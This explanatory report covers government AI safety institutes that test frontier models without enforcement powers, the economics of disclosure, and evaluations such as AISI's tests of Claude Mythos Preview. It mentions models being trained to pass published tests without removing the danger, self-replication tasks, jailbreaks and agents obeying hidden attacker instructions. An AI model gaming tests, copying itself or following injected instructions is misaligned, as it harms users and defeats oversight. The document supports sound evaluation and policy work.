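# Government oversight of AI by testing and publishing, without power to enforce

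## Which government bodies examine AI but cannot give orders?

Since 2023, Britain, the United States, Japan and several other countries have set up public bodies to study advanced artificial intelligence. Their staff test the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models, and publish some of the results. They look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems or expert knowledge of biological weapons, and for ways around the safeguards meant to stop users from exploiting those abilities. Most of these bodies have no authority over the companies that build the models, so companies provide access voluntarily and don't have to act on the findings.

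They are therefore advisory bodies, not regulators. Regulators have some or all of four legal powers that advisory bodies lack: compelling access to a product or to information about it, ordering changes, stopping a release, and imposing fines. Regulators can also test products. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, an example in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), runs cars into walls with dummies inside and shares the data with the public, but it also prescribes national safety standards. An AI institute does the equivalent of the crash tests but does not prescribe such standards.

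### Where the idea came from

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) made the case for such bodies before any existed. They wrote that governments knew too little about AI. Facial recognition, doctored video and biased image-recognition systems had all reached the market before officials understood them, and the usual remedy, calling in a group of experts, was slow and haphazard. They proposed that governments permanently employ people to measure and monitor AI. They defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as repeating the measurement over time to detect changes. They wanted much of this work done inside government, partly so that the people measuring would be close to the people making policy.

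Whittlestone and Clark expected two benefits, information and influence. Information would let a government act earlier. If AI tools for attacking computers were advancing faster than tools for defending them, for example, it could put money into defence. Influence would come from publication. If a government ranked AI products by fairness, buyers would choose better and companies would compete for the top places. Whittlestone and Clark had some evidence that publication could have this effect, but it was only one company's response to one audit. In 2018 an academic audit, "Gender Shades", found that commercial face-analysis systems worked unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM, one of the companies audited, updated its system in response.

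They did not offer measurement as a substitute for law. The first use on their list was checking whether AI systems already on the market conformed to regulation. Nor did they want privileged access to companies: officials would test what any customer could buy. The institutes that followed went further and sought pre-deployment access, the chance to test a model before its public release. This makes their findings more timely, but it also makes them more dependent. A tester who buys a product needs nothing further from its maker, whereas one who borrows an unreleased model needs the maker's consent every time. (Clark worked at Anthropic, an AI company whose models the institutes now test.)

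The British government set up the first AI safety institute. It announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, when it hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. By then the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had secured promises of pre-release access from the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*. The governments at Bletchley signed a declaration identifying the "frontier" of AI as a source of particular risk, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024.

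*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) called these three the "first wave". All were technical bodies inside government with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI rather than AI in general, and none had regulatory powers. Araujo and colleagues thought the lack of these powers had helped. It spared the institutes the procedures that come with heavier responsibilities and kept them out of some of the politics around a valuable industry, so they could stay small, hire specialists and move quickly.

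The same authors noted that being part of the state had probably helped the institutes negotiate access, since a company that refused would risk stronger enforcement later. If so, "voluntary" access depends partly on the threat of regulation, and might become harder to get wherever that threat fades. They also reported a concern that an institute working closely with companies may lose its impartiality. According to Kore and Dhawan, critics also suspect that governments may use institutes to delay stricter rules.

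### The British and American institutes

In February 2025, the government renamed the UK body the AI Security Institute (AISI) and narrowed its remit. Ministers told it to concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and removed bias and freedom of speech from its scope. Kore and Dhawan cite researchers at the British organisations Demos and the Ada Lovelace Institute, who objected that other harms would now go unexamined. An institute can publish findings only on what it has examined, so its remit limits what it can report.

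The AI Security Institute describes itself on its website as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), with more than 100 technical staff and "priority access to top models". DSIT reported in its account of the financial year 2025 to 2026 that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had access agreements with the major developers. The institute's budget was £66 million in 2025/26, and DSIT (2025) planned £60 million a year from then until 2029/30. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

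That money buys AISI expertise and computing power but does not give it authority. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026), the British minister for AI, said that the laws Parliament had passed to protect children in mills achieved little until 1833, when the state created a factory inspectorate with initially four inspectors. AISI, by contrast, has more than a hundred experts but no comparable law to enforce. Narayan also said that the government would "legislate wherever necessary", so the arrangement may not last.

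The American institute began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The federal government has adopted "super intelligence" as its term for artificial intelligence in general (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*), so the newest name does not limit the institute to studying machines cleverer than people.

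CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency within the Commerce Department. It evaluates advanced models for safety and capability, and it has a part in the administration's framework for testing frontier systems before deployment, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). It gets $10 million a year, which ABC News put at about one-eighth of the budget of AISI, its British counterpart, although CAISI is closer to the leading American companies. Those companies share models and information with it under voluntary agreements. By August 2026 the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed. But in November it asked for public comment on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "uplift" means the extra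 ability a person gains by using an AI system.

### The other institutes and their network

The rest are smaller or newer, and several do little testing of frontier models themselves. Japan's institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry. In 2024 it planned to use evaluations by partner institutes and ruled out doing its own research and development. It has since published guides to evaluating AI systems. In May 2024 Singapore designated an existing university research centre, the Digital Trust Centre, as its institute. Canada opened one in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. In January 2025 India announced an institute that would spread the research among universities. Australia announced one in November 2025 that would start work early the next year.

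South Korea's institute has a firmer legal basis than AISI but no more authority over companies. It opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state research organisation. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for such an institute by name, but it gives the science ministry the powers to investigate and fine companies.

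At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to link these bodies, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They compare methods and run joint tests, but the network cannot give binding orders to them or to companies.

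### Expert panels, and the European exception

Two international panels also advise governments, but they summarise existing research rather than test models. The first, a group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, writes the International AI Safety Report, which the governments at Bletchley commissioned. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each with around 100 contributors. AISI provides the secretariat. The report sets out what researchers know about the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and where they disagree, without recommending policies.

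The United Nations General Assembly created the other, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, by a resolution of August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals, not as delegates of their countries. They are to write an annual report that is useful to policymakers but doesn't prescribe policy, and the resolution excludes military uses of AI from their work. The panel can speak for a much wider range of countries than a network of ten, but it has no right to see information that companies keep private.

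The European Union's AI Office is the only one of these bodies that enforces a law. It belongs to the international network, has a unit for AI safety and evaluates models much as the institutes do. But under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission, acting through the Office, holds all four of the powers in the test above over the providers of general-purpose models. One body can therefore do both technical evaluation and enforcement, but the other governments have chosen, at least for now, to keep them apart or to do without enforcement.

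| Body | Founded | Legal basis | Budget | Access to models | Does it publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | November 2023 | Ministerial decision | £60m a year planned to 2029/30, plus £120m announced in October 2026 | Voluntary agreements | Yes: test results, research, trends report |
| CAISSI (US) | November 2023 | Decision of the Commerce Department | $10m a year | Voluntary agreements | Draft guidance; stopped releasing test reports in 2026 |
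| Japan's institute | February 2024 | Government decision | Unclear in 2024 | Cannot compel it; planned to draw on partners' tests | Yes: mainly guides |
| Singapore's institute | Designated May 2024 | Government designation | $37m at the centre's start in 2022 | Cannot compel it | Yes: research |
| South Korea's institute | November 2024 | AI Basic Act, since January 2026 | Part of ETRI | Cannot compel it | Yes: research |
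| Canada's institute | November 2024 | Government decision | C$50m over five years | Cannot compel it | Yes: research |
| International AI Safety Report | Commissioned November 2023 | Agreement at the Bletchley summit | Secretariat from the UK | None; reviews existing research | Yes: full reports in 2025 and 2026 |
| UN scientific panel | August 2025 | General Assembly resolution | Support from the UN secretariat | None; reviews existing research | Yes: annual report |
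| EU AI Office (for contrast) | Early 2024 | Commission decision and the AI Act | €46.5m to set up | Can compel it by law | Yes: guidance and codes of practice |

### Who is listening

A body that cannot give orders depends on others to act on its findings, which have three possible audiences. The company that built the model is often the first to hear. If testers find a way around the model's safeguards before release, the company can repair them before the public is affected, and it may not want anyone else to know. Governments are the second audience, and the main one for AISI, which describes its mission as equipping them with a scientific understanding of the risks. Unlike an institute, ministers and legislators can spend money, warn other departments or pass laws. The third audience is the public, including customers, investors, journalists, other researchers and voters, any of whom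 may put pressure on a company or a minister.

The three audiences do not always receive the same information, or receive it at the same time. An institute may report its findings privately to a company and never publish them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company acted on them. It may also write to one audience in a public letter that the others can read. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), written by the institute's two directors, appeared on AISI's website on 30 November 2026. Officials who want only to inform a prime minister can do so privately, whereas a public letter also lets other people ask the prime minister for an answer.

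## How can publishing a finding change behaviour?

A published test result doesn't oblige anyone to act, so it can change behaviour only by changing what people expect. It might change what customers expect of a product, what a company expects customers or lawmakers to do next, or what a minister expects to happen if the government does nothing. Economists and political scientists have identified several ways this can happen, mostly from cases outside AI. Each requires particular conditions, some of which an AI institute meets more easily than others.

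### Customers notice, then companies

The most familiar way is through customers, who can avoid a business that gets a bad result. Los Angeles County decided in 1997 that restaurants must display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. Diners see the grade when they choose where to eat, some of them avoid restaurants with a C, and the owners notice the lost business and clean their kitchens. In *The Political Economy of Transparency*, Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) called this sequence an "action cycle" and divided it into six steps: a government sets up a disclosure system, the system produces new information, users take it in, users act differently, the company notices, and the company responds. If any step fails, the steps after it don't happen.

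Users take in information when it serves their own aims, when its timing and form suit the way they already make choices, and when they can understand it. Companies respond under similar conditions. The users' reaction has to affect something the company cares about, such as profit or reputation, and managers have to be able to detect it, interpret it correctly and act on it in time. A carmaker with a design cycle of three or four years, for example, cannot respond quickly to a bad safety rating. In a later article, *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies*, Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006) called this combination "double-sided embeddedness" and judged it the most important condition for success.

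Publishing a finding often fails to change behaviour. Fung and colleagues found that American rules requiring employers to label hazardous substances had little impact, partly because workers could not easily change jobs or working conditions. Even when behaviour does change, the change may not serve the policy's purpose. A shopper who reads the label may choose biscuits that are low in calories but high in saturated fat, which does not reduce the risk of heart disease. Similarly, an AI company could train a model to pass the published test without removing the underlying danger.

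Pressure from customers is probably weakest for the very risks that the institutes were set up to study. A bank choosing between two models has good reason to care whether attackers can hijack one of them. It has less reason to care whether a model helps novices make biological weapons, because the harm would fall on strangers, and some buyers might even take such a finding as a sign that the model is capable. Fung and colleagues were also writing about laws that force companies to disclose information, and they argued that only governments can compel disclosure and require everyone to use the same measures and timetable. An institute that relies on voluntary agreements can only ask for these things.

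Companies sometimes act before information about them is published, because managers guess how customers and neighbours will react. American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first public figures on their emissions came out, and food companies launched healthier products well before nutritional labels became compulsory. Managers can only do this if they know that publication is coming, so a fixed publication date can change behaviour before anything is published.

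### When silence counts as bad news

Publication can also put pressure on companies that have published nothing. If three of four AI companies release their results on a well-known safety test and the fourth does not, customers may well guess that its results were poor.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed how far this guessing can go with the example of a box that buyers know holds at most 100 apples. The seller knows the number and cannot lie about it, since anyone can count the apples afterwards. A seller with a full box will say so. Buyers can then infer that an unlabelled box holds at most 99, which gives a seller with 99 a reason to disclose too, and the same reasoning applies to every lower number. Only the seller of an empty box gains nothing by disclosing, so buyers take silence to mean that there are no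 apples. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman and a buyer who treats anything left out with "extreme skepticism", and remarked that the two could equally be a regulated firm and its regulator.

This is attractive for a body that cannot compel anyone, because it would only have to offer a credible test. Companies with good results would publish them, those with middling results would follow so as not to look worse than they were, and those that stayed silent would stand out. But sellers disclose much less than the theory predicts, and *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) treats the reason as one of the main theoretical questions in the field.

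Many claims are hard to check. Grossman's analysis leaves out statements such as "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", because a patient cannot easily verify them. "Our model is safe" is similarly hard to verify. An institute can replace it with something an outsider can verify, such as a score on a named test that the institute ran itself.

The argument also assumes that sellers know the quality of what they sell. If some do not, sellers with bad news can stay silent and pass as uninformed, a result that *Certification Design with Common Values* credits to the economist Ronald Dye. An AI company that has never tested its model for some danger has nothing to report, and outsiders cannot tell it from a company that ran the test and is withholding a bad result. Companies may even avoid testing so that nobody can later demand the results. Outside testing weakens the excuse of having no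 results, provided the public knows which models the institute has tested.

Readers also have limited time. Milgrom analysed a version in which the salesman has many pieces of data and the buyer can absorb only a few. The salesman reports the most favourable few, and even a suspicious buyer never learns the rest. A company that releases a long safety document can do something similar by putting the most favourable results on the first page.

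Finally, people may not be suspicious enough of silence. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) reports a laboratory test of this with 324 participants. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. A receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. In theory, every sender with a 2 or more should reveal it, and receivers should take silence to mean 1. About 95% of senders with a 4 or a 5 did reveal it, but most of those with a 2 hid it and earned more by doing so, because receivers guessed too high. Receivers knew that senders with a 1 would stay silent, but underestimated how often those with a 2 or a 3 would reveal their number.

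Participants came to play as the theory predicts only in sessions where they swapped roles and learned the true number after every round. Swapping roles alone was not enough. Neither were overall statistics about who had disclosed what, which Jin and colleagues gave to some groups late in the session. Their game is far simpler than a market for AI, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But an AI company's customers seldom get feedback like the true number, and they may never find out what a missing test result would have shown.

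### The threat of a law

A company may respond to a finding because it fears what the government will do next. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied environmental self-regulation in two European industries. The "shadow of hierarchy" is the prospect of government intervention. They found that the threat of legislation made companies willing to regulate themselves.

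A published finding can make managers think a new law is more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that a law would cost a company £50 million and managers think it has a 10% chance of passing. The expected cost is £5 million, so a voluntary safeguard costing £8 million is not worth buying. Then an institute publishes an alarming result, and managers raise their estimate to 30%. The expected cost is now £15 million, so the safeguard is worth buying if it removes the threat of the law.

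That last condition is hard to meet because a law usually covers a whole industry. One company's good conduct may not prevent it, and each company would prefer the others to bear the expense. Suijs and colleagues (2019), in the *RAND Journal of Economics*, cite hedge funds as an industry that did not become open enough to avert regulation, and new laws followed in the United States and Europe. American companies likewise did not tell investors enough about executives' pay, and the securities regulator has required increasing disclosure since 1992. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so they should find it easier to coordinate than hedge funds did, though a single holdout could still spoil the effort.

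The threat of legislation must also last. Héritier and Eckert found that once the two industries had averted legislation, government supervision of their promises was weak, and differences in their performance depended on market incentives. An institute could supply some of the missing supervision by repeating its tests and publishing the results, but not the threat itself, which depends on whether ministers and legislators look ready to pass a law. A government that rules out legislation weakens the effect of its institute's findings and probably also the institute's access to models, which is likely to depend on the same threat.

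### A reason and an occasion to act

Ministers and legislators have more problems than they have time to address. A published finding can move one problem up their list, which political scientists call agenda-setting. A minister who already wanted to act can cite the finding as a reason to do so. Journalists and opposition politicians will also ask what the government intends to do about it, so the minister needs to have an answer ready.

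Fung and colleagues recount two well-known examples from American history. Journalists described filthy conditions in large meatpacking plants and alleged that adulterated food was killing people, and Congress passed the Food and Drug Act of 1906. Millions of Americans lost their savings after the stock market crash of 1929, and Congress passed laws in 1933 and 1934 that made companies selling shares to the public reveal their earnings and liabilities. These cases are only partly encouraging for an AI institute, because the public was already frightened or poorer and did not need an official tester to point out the problem. An institute usually reports on a danger that has not yet hurt anyone, which makes it easier to put off a response.

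Yet this route needs very few readers, which is an advantage over the one through customers. One minister with the power to act can be enough, and the minister has reason to care about harm to strangers. The finding has to reach someone with that power while a decision, such as a budget or a bill, is still open, and it helps if there is something specific to do. The letter from AISI's directors in November 2026 was at least addressed to someone with that power, the prime minister.

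### How far should a test result change a minister's mind?

Even a minister who wants to follow the evidence should not act on every alarming test result. How much weight a result deserves depends on how often the test is wrong and on what the minister believed beforehand. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, combines the two.

Take a minister who thinks, before any test, that a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. The minister will act, perhaps by proposing emergency legislation, if that chance reaches 50%. An institute has a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. After an alarm, the chance that the model is dangerous is

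(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.24 ≈ 67%.

Applied to 100 models, 20 of them dangerous, the same test flags 16 of the dangerous models and 8 of the 80 safe ones. Because 16 of its 24 alarms are right, the minister acts when a model is flagged. Of the 76 models the test clears, 4 are dangerous, so a clear result cuts the chance of danger from 20% to about 5%.

If the test instead wrongly flags 25% of safe models, it still catches 16 dangerous ones but also raises 20 false alarms. An alarm is then right only 16 times in 36, or 44% of the time, so the minister does nothing. The test is still informative, because an alarm more than doubles the chance that a model is dangerous, but no result would change this minister's decision. False alarms outnumber correct ones because there are four safe models for every dangerous one. For an alarm to be right at least 50% of the time with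 this catch rate, the test must wrongly flag no more than 20% of safe models.

The minister's starting estimate also matters. A colleague who began at 10% would reach only 47% after an alarm from the better test, and would not act either. Two reasonable people can therefore read the same published finding and reach different decisions. If the institute publishes its error rates along with its results, they can at least see where they disagree.

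So far the minister has seen every result. Suppose instead the institute announces only alarms. If it announces all of them, a model without an announced alarm has the same 5% chance of being dangerous as one with a clear result. But suppose the institute never publishes half of the better test's alarms, whether or not the model is dangerous, perhaps because companies object. Of the 24 alarms, 12 go unpublished, and 8 of these concern dangerous models. The number of models without an announced alarm rises from 76 to 88, and the number of dangerous ones among them rises from 4 to 12. A model without an announced alarm now has a 14% chance of being dangerous.

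| What the minister sees | Dangerous models (of 20) | Safe models (of 80) | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Better test, all results known** | | | |
| Alarm | 16 | 8 | 67% |
| Clear result | 4 | 72 | 5% |
| **Worse test, all results known** | | | |
| Alarm | 16 | 20 | 44% |
| Clear result | 4 | 60 | 6% |
| **Better test, half of alarms suppressed** | | | |
| Published alarm | 8 | 4 | 67% |
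| Silence | 12 | 76 | 14% |

A published alarm is as reliable as before, because suppression removes true and false alarms at the same rate. But the minister hears fewer alarms, and so takes no action on 8 dangerous models that the institute had caught. The risk when no alarm is published also rises from 5% to 14%, so a hospital that accepts a risk of at most 10% can no longer rely on silence. If the hospital doesn't know about the suppression, it will keep relying on silence and accept more risk than it intends to.

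### Why a promise to publish matters

An institute can make silence informative again by promising, before it runs a test, to publish the result whatever it is. Kamenica and Gentzkow analysed the value of such a promise in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). In their model, a "sender" decides what information to produce, and a "receiver" sees it and acts. The receiver knows that the sender has its own motives.

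Their main example is a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to be right. Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. If the prosecutor could declare everyone guilty regardless of the facts, the judge would ignore the declaration and acquit all 100. Suppose instead that the law requires the prosecutor to report in full whatever the investigation finds. A perfect investigation would then lead to 30 convictions, but the prosecutor can get 60 by designing one that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows how the investigation was designed but still convicts all 60, because it is right half the time when it points to guilt, which is just enough to meet the judge's standard.

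All this assumes that the prosecutor cannot hide or distort the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that a sender bound in this way does at least as well as it could under any weaker commitment. An institute that keeps a promise to publish therefore gains influence, because the minister knows it would also have published a reassuring result and so can work out what an alarm means.

The prosecutor's 30 innocent convicts also show that a sender who promises to report honestly can still slant the choice of test. In the example of the 100 models, an institute eager for action could use a test that flags all 20 dangerous models and 20 of the safe ones. Each flagged model would then have exactly a 50% chance of being dangerous, and the minister would act on all 40. A company has the opposite interest. At a 20% chance of danger the minister already leaves it alone, so it gains nothing by informing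 the minister and would do best with no test or a poor one. The test that wrongly flags 25% of safe models would suit it very well, because the company could publish every result without risking government action.

The design of the test therefore also needs to be set in advance. Kamenica and Gentzkow cite medicine's procedure for this as a real example of commitment. Leading medical journals will consider a randomised trial only if the researchers entered it in a public register before enrolling any patients, and departing from the registered design invalidates the study.

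Even then, a tester could publish the promised result, run further tests in private, and release only the results it likes. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) showed that this possibility can hurt the tester itself. If the audience is unsure enough about how many extra tests the tester can run, and the tester stands to gain from picking among them, the tester can't achieve as much as it could with a promise that covered every test.

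In theory, a promise to publish is not always necessary. Kamenica and Gentzkow found that a sender free to conceal results ends up no better or worse off than one bound to report them, as long as the receiver knows which test took place and can verify whatever the sender reveals. This is another case of unravelling, because the receiver treats a missing result as a bad one. More recent papers, including *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) and *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), identify other settings in which a sender can achieve the same outcome without a binding commitment. An institute that cannot promise to publish its results could therefore still do some good by announcing which models it has tested, and for what.

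But that substitute works only if readers assume the worst about a missing result. Participants in Jin and colleagues' experiment did so only after many rounds of immediate feedback. A minister makes few decisions of this kind, and may not learn for years, if ever, what an institute left out. If the institute publishes everything it promised to, the minister does not have to guess what a missing result would have shown.

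## How do AI institutes test models and decide what to publish?

An institute can publish findings only about models it can access, and for most frontier models it needs the maker's consent. Its staff then choose tests, run them, tell the company what they found and decide how much to publish. Most of this happens out of public view. But in April 2026, when AISI evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model unusually good at hacking, it published enough numbers for outsiders to follow the work closely.

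### Borrowing the model

UK AISI's testing and research with AI companies is voluntary. By February 2024, three months after it opened, the institute had begun testing models before their release. Its *Updates on AISI's work*, a running index of its publications, lists two joint tests with the American institute in late 2024, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. AISI has since signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind and begun a collaboration with Microsoft on dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

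The model a company gives an institute to test may differ from the one its customers get, for example because it is unfinished. One of the three models tested in UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* was a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. Testing an early version gives the company time to act on the results, but the final version may behave differently.

The model being tested may also lack some of its protections. Companies usually run frontier models alongside classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous requests and answers. AISI, as a trusted tester, can switch these off to learn what the model could do for someone who got past them, but it has to leave them on to test the safeguards. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American centre CAISI, measured the abilities of leading American models with the filters off and tested the safeguards on the versions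 available to the public. A high score in a capability test therefore doesn't mean that an ordinary customer could get the same help.

Institutes can test open-weight models without an agreement with the developer. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can download and run it. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, from a public website and ran it on rented servers.

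### Choosing the tests

UK AISI usually tests the same ability in several ways, because simple tests are easy to repeat but differ greatly from situations in which a model could cause real harm. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes this approach in chemistry and biology. The institute starts with more than 280 written questions in each subject. People with doctorates or similar experience score about 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first outscored the biology experts in 2024 and now do so by up to 60%.

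AISI also asks models to write laboratory instructions, because knowing the answers is not enough to carry out an experiment. An automated grader marks the instructions out of 10, and a mark below 5 means something essential is missing. The institute had some of the instructions tried in a real laboratory to check that the marks were meaningful.

In a third type of test, people without scientific training tried to write instructions for recovering a virus, some with AI models and others with only the internet. The odds of producing workable instructions were 4.7 times as high for those with AI. (If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, those odds would mean that 54% of the AI group did, not 94%.) This type of test comes closest to measuring "uplift", though participants only wrote the instructions and didn't carry them out.

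To test autonomy, AISI gives models software tasks and simplified versions of the steps a model would need to copy itself onto other computers. Success on these copying tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The tests measure whether a model can do something when told to. When AISI published the Trends Report, it had no evidence of models trying to copy themselves unprompted. To test safeguards, specialists try to write "jailbreaks", inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse, and AISI compares how much effort the jailbreaks take.

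### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test. In the first, called capture-the-flag, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden data. AISI sorts these challenges by difficulty, from those a technically minded beginner could solve to those for experts. No model had solved an expert challenge before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded on expert challenges 73% of the time, averaged over five runs.

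A real attack requires many such skills in sequence. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 computers and a 32-step route from first exploration to full control. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the route. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps across them all. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

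Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can do something, but not how reliably. A model with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% could plausibly succeed three times in ten. In May, AISI reported that a newer version had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). That increase could easily be luck. The same version also solved "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

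From its April results, UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone had directed it to and given it access. But the simulated networks had no defenders and little of the security software that a real company might use, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. The model's failure on Cooling Tower also did not prove that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching that equipment.

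The scores may also be too low. AISI limited each attempt on the networks to 100 million tokens (fragments of text, each about the length of a short word), and the model was still making progress at the limit. An attacker with more money could run it for longer.

Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber abilities. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts. An institute can't settle such an argument alone, but it can run the same tests on both companies' models. AISI found that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish. The sceptics were therefore right that Mythos Preview was not unique, but both models could carry out the simulated attack.

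### Telling the company, then the public

Whoever finds a weakness in a model's safeguards should usually tell the company first, because attackers could use it. In computer security, people who find a flaw customarily tell the maker privately, allow time for a repair and then publish. In September 2025 AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber-defence agency, explored how to adapt this custom to AI safeguards. It doesn't fit perfectly, because a programmer can often fix a faulty line of code for good, whereas a way of talking a model into misbehaving may work again with different wording.

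A company cannot repair a dangerous ability in the same way, but if it gets the results early, it can strengthen the filters, restrict who gets the model or delay the launch. The public version can wait until the model has been announced. AISI published its account of Mythos Preview after Anthropic's announcement. The account gave the success rates, the number of attempts, the token limits and the test that the model failed. It also told organisations how to protect themselves, for instance by installing security updates promptly and keeping good logs.

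An assessment of an open-weight model may be most useful if it is published before the weights, since nobody can recall them once they are out. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and the American centre published a joint assessment on 23 July, although neither could have stopped the company from publishing the weights (CAISI, 2026).

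They had less evidence because they worked quickly. Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from a single set of 41 tasks, so its margin of error was wider than other models'. In a simulated attack called The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

### Trends and the open-weight gap

Some publications cover many models. AISI's Trends Report drew on two years of tests to show overall progress, not to compare particular models or developers. AISI found that specialists needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier, at least for certain kinds of malicious request. This is good evidence that a company can make misuse much harder, but AISI also found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

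A report of this kind is more useful to a minister deciding whether safeguards deserve attention than to a customer choosing which model to buy. It also goes out of date quickly. AISI measured cyber tasks by how long a human expert would take to complete them, and estimated that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. By February 2026 it had reduced its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

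Defenders who can use the best closed models, which are available only through the developer, have some time to prepare before anyone can download a similar model and remove its safeguards. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put that time at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

To get this figure, testers matched each open model with the closed model that performed most like it and counted the months between their releases. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier in February. On the simulated networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier in November 2025. AISI trusted the second comparison less because there were fewer networks than short tasks.

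The range describes the best open model more than open models in general. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from another Chinese developer, was only five months behind on the short tasks. But on The Last Ones, it did worse than a closed model that had been released seven months earlier and had not been at the frontier. A full attempt with DeepSeek V4 Pro cost an estimated $1.19, compared with about $85 for either Opus model.

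The method also can't predict how long open models will take to match the newest closed ones, because it measures how long they took to catch up with older ones. UK AISI acknowledged this limit for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, whose leap in ability had prompted international warnings. Defenders who plan on having seven months may have more or less time.

### The American evaluations of Chinese models

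In its AI Action Plan of 2025, the Trump administration told CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results. That September CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. An agent built on the same DeepSeek model was 12 times as likely as the American models to obey hidden instructions from an attacker. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

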